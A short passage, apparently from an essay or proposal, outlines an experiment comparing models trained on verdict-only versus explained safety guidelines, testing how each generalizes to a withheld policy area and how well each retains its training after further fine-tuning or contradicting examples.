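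A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same requests, one with guidelines that only give a verdict and one with guidelines that explain it. Both sets of training data would leave out one area of the policy, such as household chemicals. The developer would then test each copy on that area, with and without the missing policy in the prompt. The developer would repeat the tests after ordinary further training, and again after adding a small share of examples that contradict the policy, to measure how much of its earlier training each copy had kept. Each test should include both harmless and harmful requests.
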